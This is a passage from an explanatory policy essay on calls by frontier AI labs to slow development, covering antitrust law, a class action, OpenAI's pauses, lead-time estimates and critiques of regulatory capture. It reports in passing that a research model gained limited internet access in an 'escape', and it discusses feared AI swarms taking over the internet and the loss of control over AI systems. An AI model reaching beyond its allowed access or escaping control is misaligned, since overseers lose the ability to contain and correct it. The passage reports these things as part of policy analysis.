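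This may well work for evaluators or published risk reports, which are inexpensive and attract staff. It is less likely to work for delay. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others, and a company that slows down alone may soon lose its lead.

### Why the leaders want a law

The four chief executives could have tried to agree on a speed limit among themselves. But as Axios suggested, their companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where promises have to be backed by penalties. If one company broke the limit, its rivals could do little except resume racing, but a government could fine the company or stop its training.

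A law would also cover companies that would not have joined a voluntary agreement. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down but Google did not, their nearest competitor outside the agreement might be only weeks behind. If a law covered every American laboratory, the nearest competitor outside it would probably be a Chinese company further behind, so each American company could wait longer without being overtaken.

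Amodei gave another reason in September when he wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", a reference to competition law, and need government support.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices. They judge most others by their actual effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

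Laboratories that share research on how to detect a deceptive model run little legal risk under these rules. A common safety test is also unlikely to be illegal if companies remain free to decide what they build and when. A promise to delay training or hold back better products is much riskier, because competition is supposed to produce better products sooner. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

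Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the ban and held that the question was its effect on competition, not whether competition was good for the public. A laboratory that defended a slowdown by saying that competition in AI is dangerous would be making a similar argument. It might do better to argue that customers value safe products, so a narrow safety agreement improves what the companies compete to sell.

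The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing lost competition against safety.

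The companies can request such guidance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The letter does not stop customers from suing. A 1984 law, since extended, reduces the damages for registered joint research from triple to single. It generally does not protect an agreement that restricts what members research outside the joint project, so it would help a shared safety laboratory more than an agreement to slow development. Even so, the lawyer Evan Miller sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

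On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, four paying users filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down and so made subscriptions less valuable.

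The plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). To win, they will need to show an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than similar behaviour to support a claim of conspiracy, and companies may each decide to slow down after reading what the others have published. Four endorsements in nine hours look coordinated, but they do not show that anyone promised to delay a particular model.

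The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have protected such lobbying since 1961, even when rivals lobby together for their own benefit. The companies can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on how fast they develop AI, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed on one privately.

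They have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect the laboratories in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler reported the cartel and escaped a fine of about €727 million. Members of a secret pact between laboratories would have the same incentive to report it, because the authorities offer immunity to the first member who does.

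### OpenAI stops alone

OpenAI paused some of its work twice without an agreement. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

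OpenAI used the time to change how it develops and releases models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

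Neither pause appears to have led a rival to stop training. Amodei's call came between the two pauses, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". OpenAI was still in its second pause when it signed the White House accord, whose terms allowed the other signatories to keep training.

The pauses lasted about 25 days in all, and the August one covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI may have lost little by pausing compared with what it stood to lose from another escape, so it had good reason to stop even if nobody followed. A company can pause to fix its own faults, but it would find it much harder to stop for a year on the grounds that the whole field was moving too fast, because everyone would share the benefits while its own shareholders bore the losses.

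### How much time the leaders can afford

If all the leading laboratories slow down together while everyone else continues, the time they can take depends on how far behind the others are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

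If the followers keep their pace, the leaders can fall behind their original schedule by no more than the length of their lead before the followers catch up. With a three-month lead, they could stop completely for three months. They could instead work at half speed for six months, but they would make three months' progress in that time, so the delay would still be three months.

Amodei's proposed wait would use up the leaders' three-month lead if it lasted 90 days. A 60-day wait would leave them about one month ahead, and a second would put them about a month behind.

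The followers might also slow down, however, because they learn partly from the leaders. They read published methods, and some train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic wants "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison quotes it. If followers have no new models to copy, they may progress more slowly:

| Leaders stop with a lead of | Followers keep their pace | Followers slow to half | Followers slow to a quarter |
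|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |

In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the companies could gain the time they needed without giving up the American lead. If that lead is three months, Chinese laboratories would have to slow to between 12.5% and 25% of their present pace. If it is six and a half months, they would have to slow to between 27% and 54%. Limits on chips and distillation might achieve part of this slowdown, but the longer delay almost certainly needs China's cooperation.

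These gaps are a rough guide to how much a coalition could slow down without losing its lead. Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores of publicly available models, but the race is between the best models each laboratory has, including unreleased ones. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos's hacking ability in April while the model was still unreleased, so the leaders may be further ahead than their products suggest. Chinese laboratories may also be holding back their best work.

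The figures also measure past gaps. A laboratory whose model matches what the leaders had three months ago will not necessarily match their present models in three months, because it may have fewer chips or may have imitated the leaders' answers without learning how to make the next discovery. A laboratory can also catch up on a test and remain far behind at automating research, the ability that might decide a race to superintelligence.

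Epoch's estimate covers only cybersecurity, but it is a better guide to the attack that Amodei fears. He suggested that a leading laboratory could build a swarm able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. If he is right and the present gap holds, openly available models would follow between about September 2027 and April 2028. A pause by the leaders might postpone the first such swarm, but not beyond that later period unless the followers slowed down too. Defenders could still use those months to repair vulnerable software.

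### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. One way this could happen is through fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost every laboratory $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. A law could avoid most of this by applying only to the very largest training projects.

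A slowdown could also save the leaders money. Suppose four rivals each spend $10 billion a quarter on bigger models, mainly to keep up with each other. If all four pause this spending for a quarter, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers. They would gain whether or not they cared about safety, but customers would wait longer for better products. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought the calls had more to do with how the companies make money than with the danger.

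Some critics favour strict regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

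The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could cover the period before Congress passes a law. But the suspicion is much more reasonable about an exemption than about a law, because an exemption would let the companies choose their own limits and drop them when they became inconvenient. Under a law with independent evaluators, others would set the limits, and the 60 to 90 days would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models. Sacks's charge is therefore a good reason to examine how a law would treat small competitors, but not to reject every limit that a large company supports.

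### China, and rules that may be too weak

Amodei shares the fear of helping China. In November he rejected a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep American limits on chip exports while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. This makes the bargain harder for China to accept, because it would be agreeing to slow down while in second place and while its rival kept the better chips. Yet if the United States lifted those limits to win an agreement, it would lose much of the lead that lets it slow down without falling behind.

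Trump was less worried about the technology itself. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about it, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. If he is right, even a three-month delay would give up an advantage for no benefit. But a leader that hurries to stay ahead of China may first lose control of its own AI systems if Amodei is right about the next year.

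People who worry most about AI complain that the proposals are too weak. Days before Amodei's September call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

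Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not need a licence, so a company might be able to choose lenient ones. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

That last condition could defeat the purpose of a waiting period. Officials would need the 60 to 90 days most when a model looked capable of helping to build something dangerous but had not yet done so. They could then show a court that the model was powerful and poorly understood, but probably not that disaster was about to happen. If the law instead made the company prove that the next step was safe, officials would have a real chance to stop it. Cautious companies would also have less reason to fear that a rival would go ahead after presenting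 weaker evidence.
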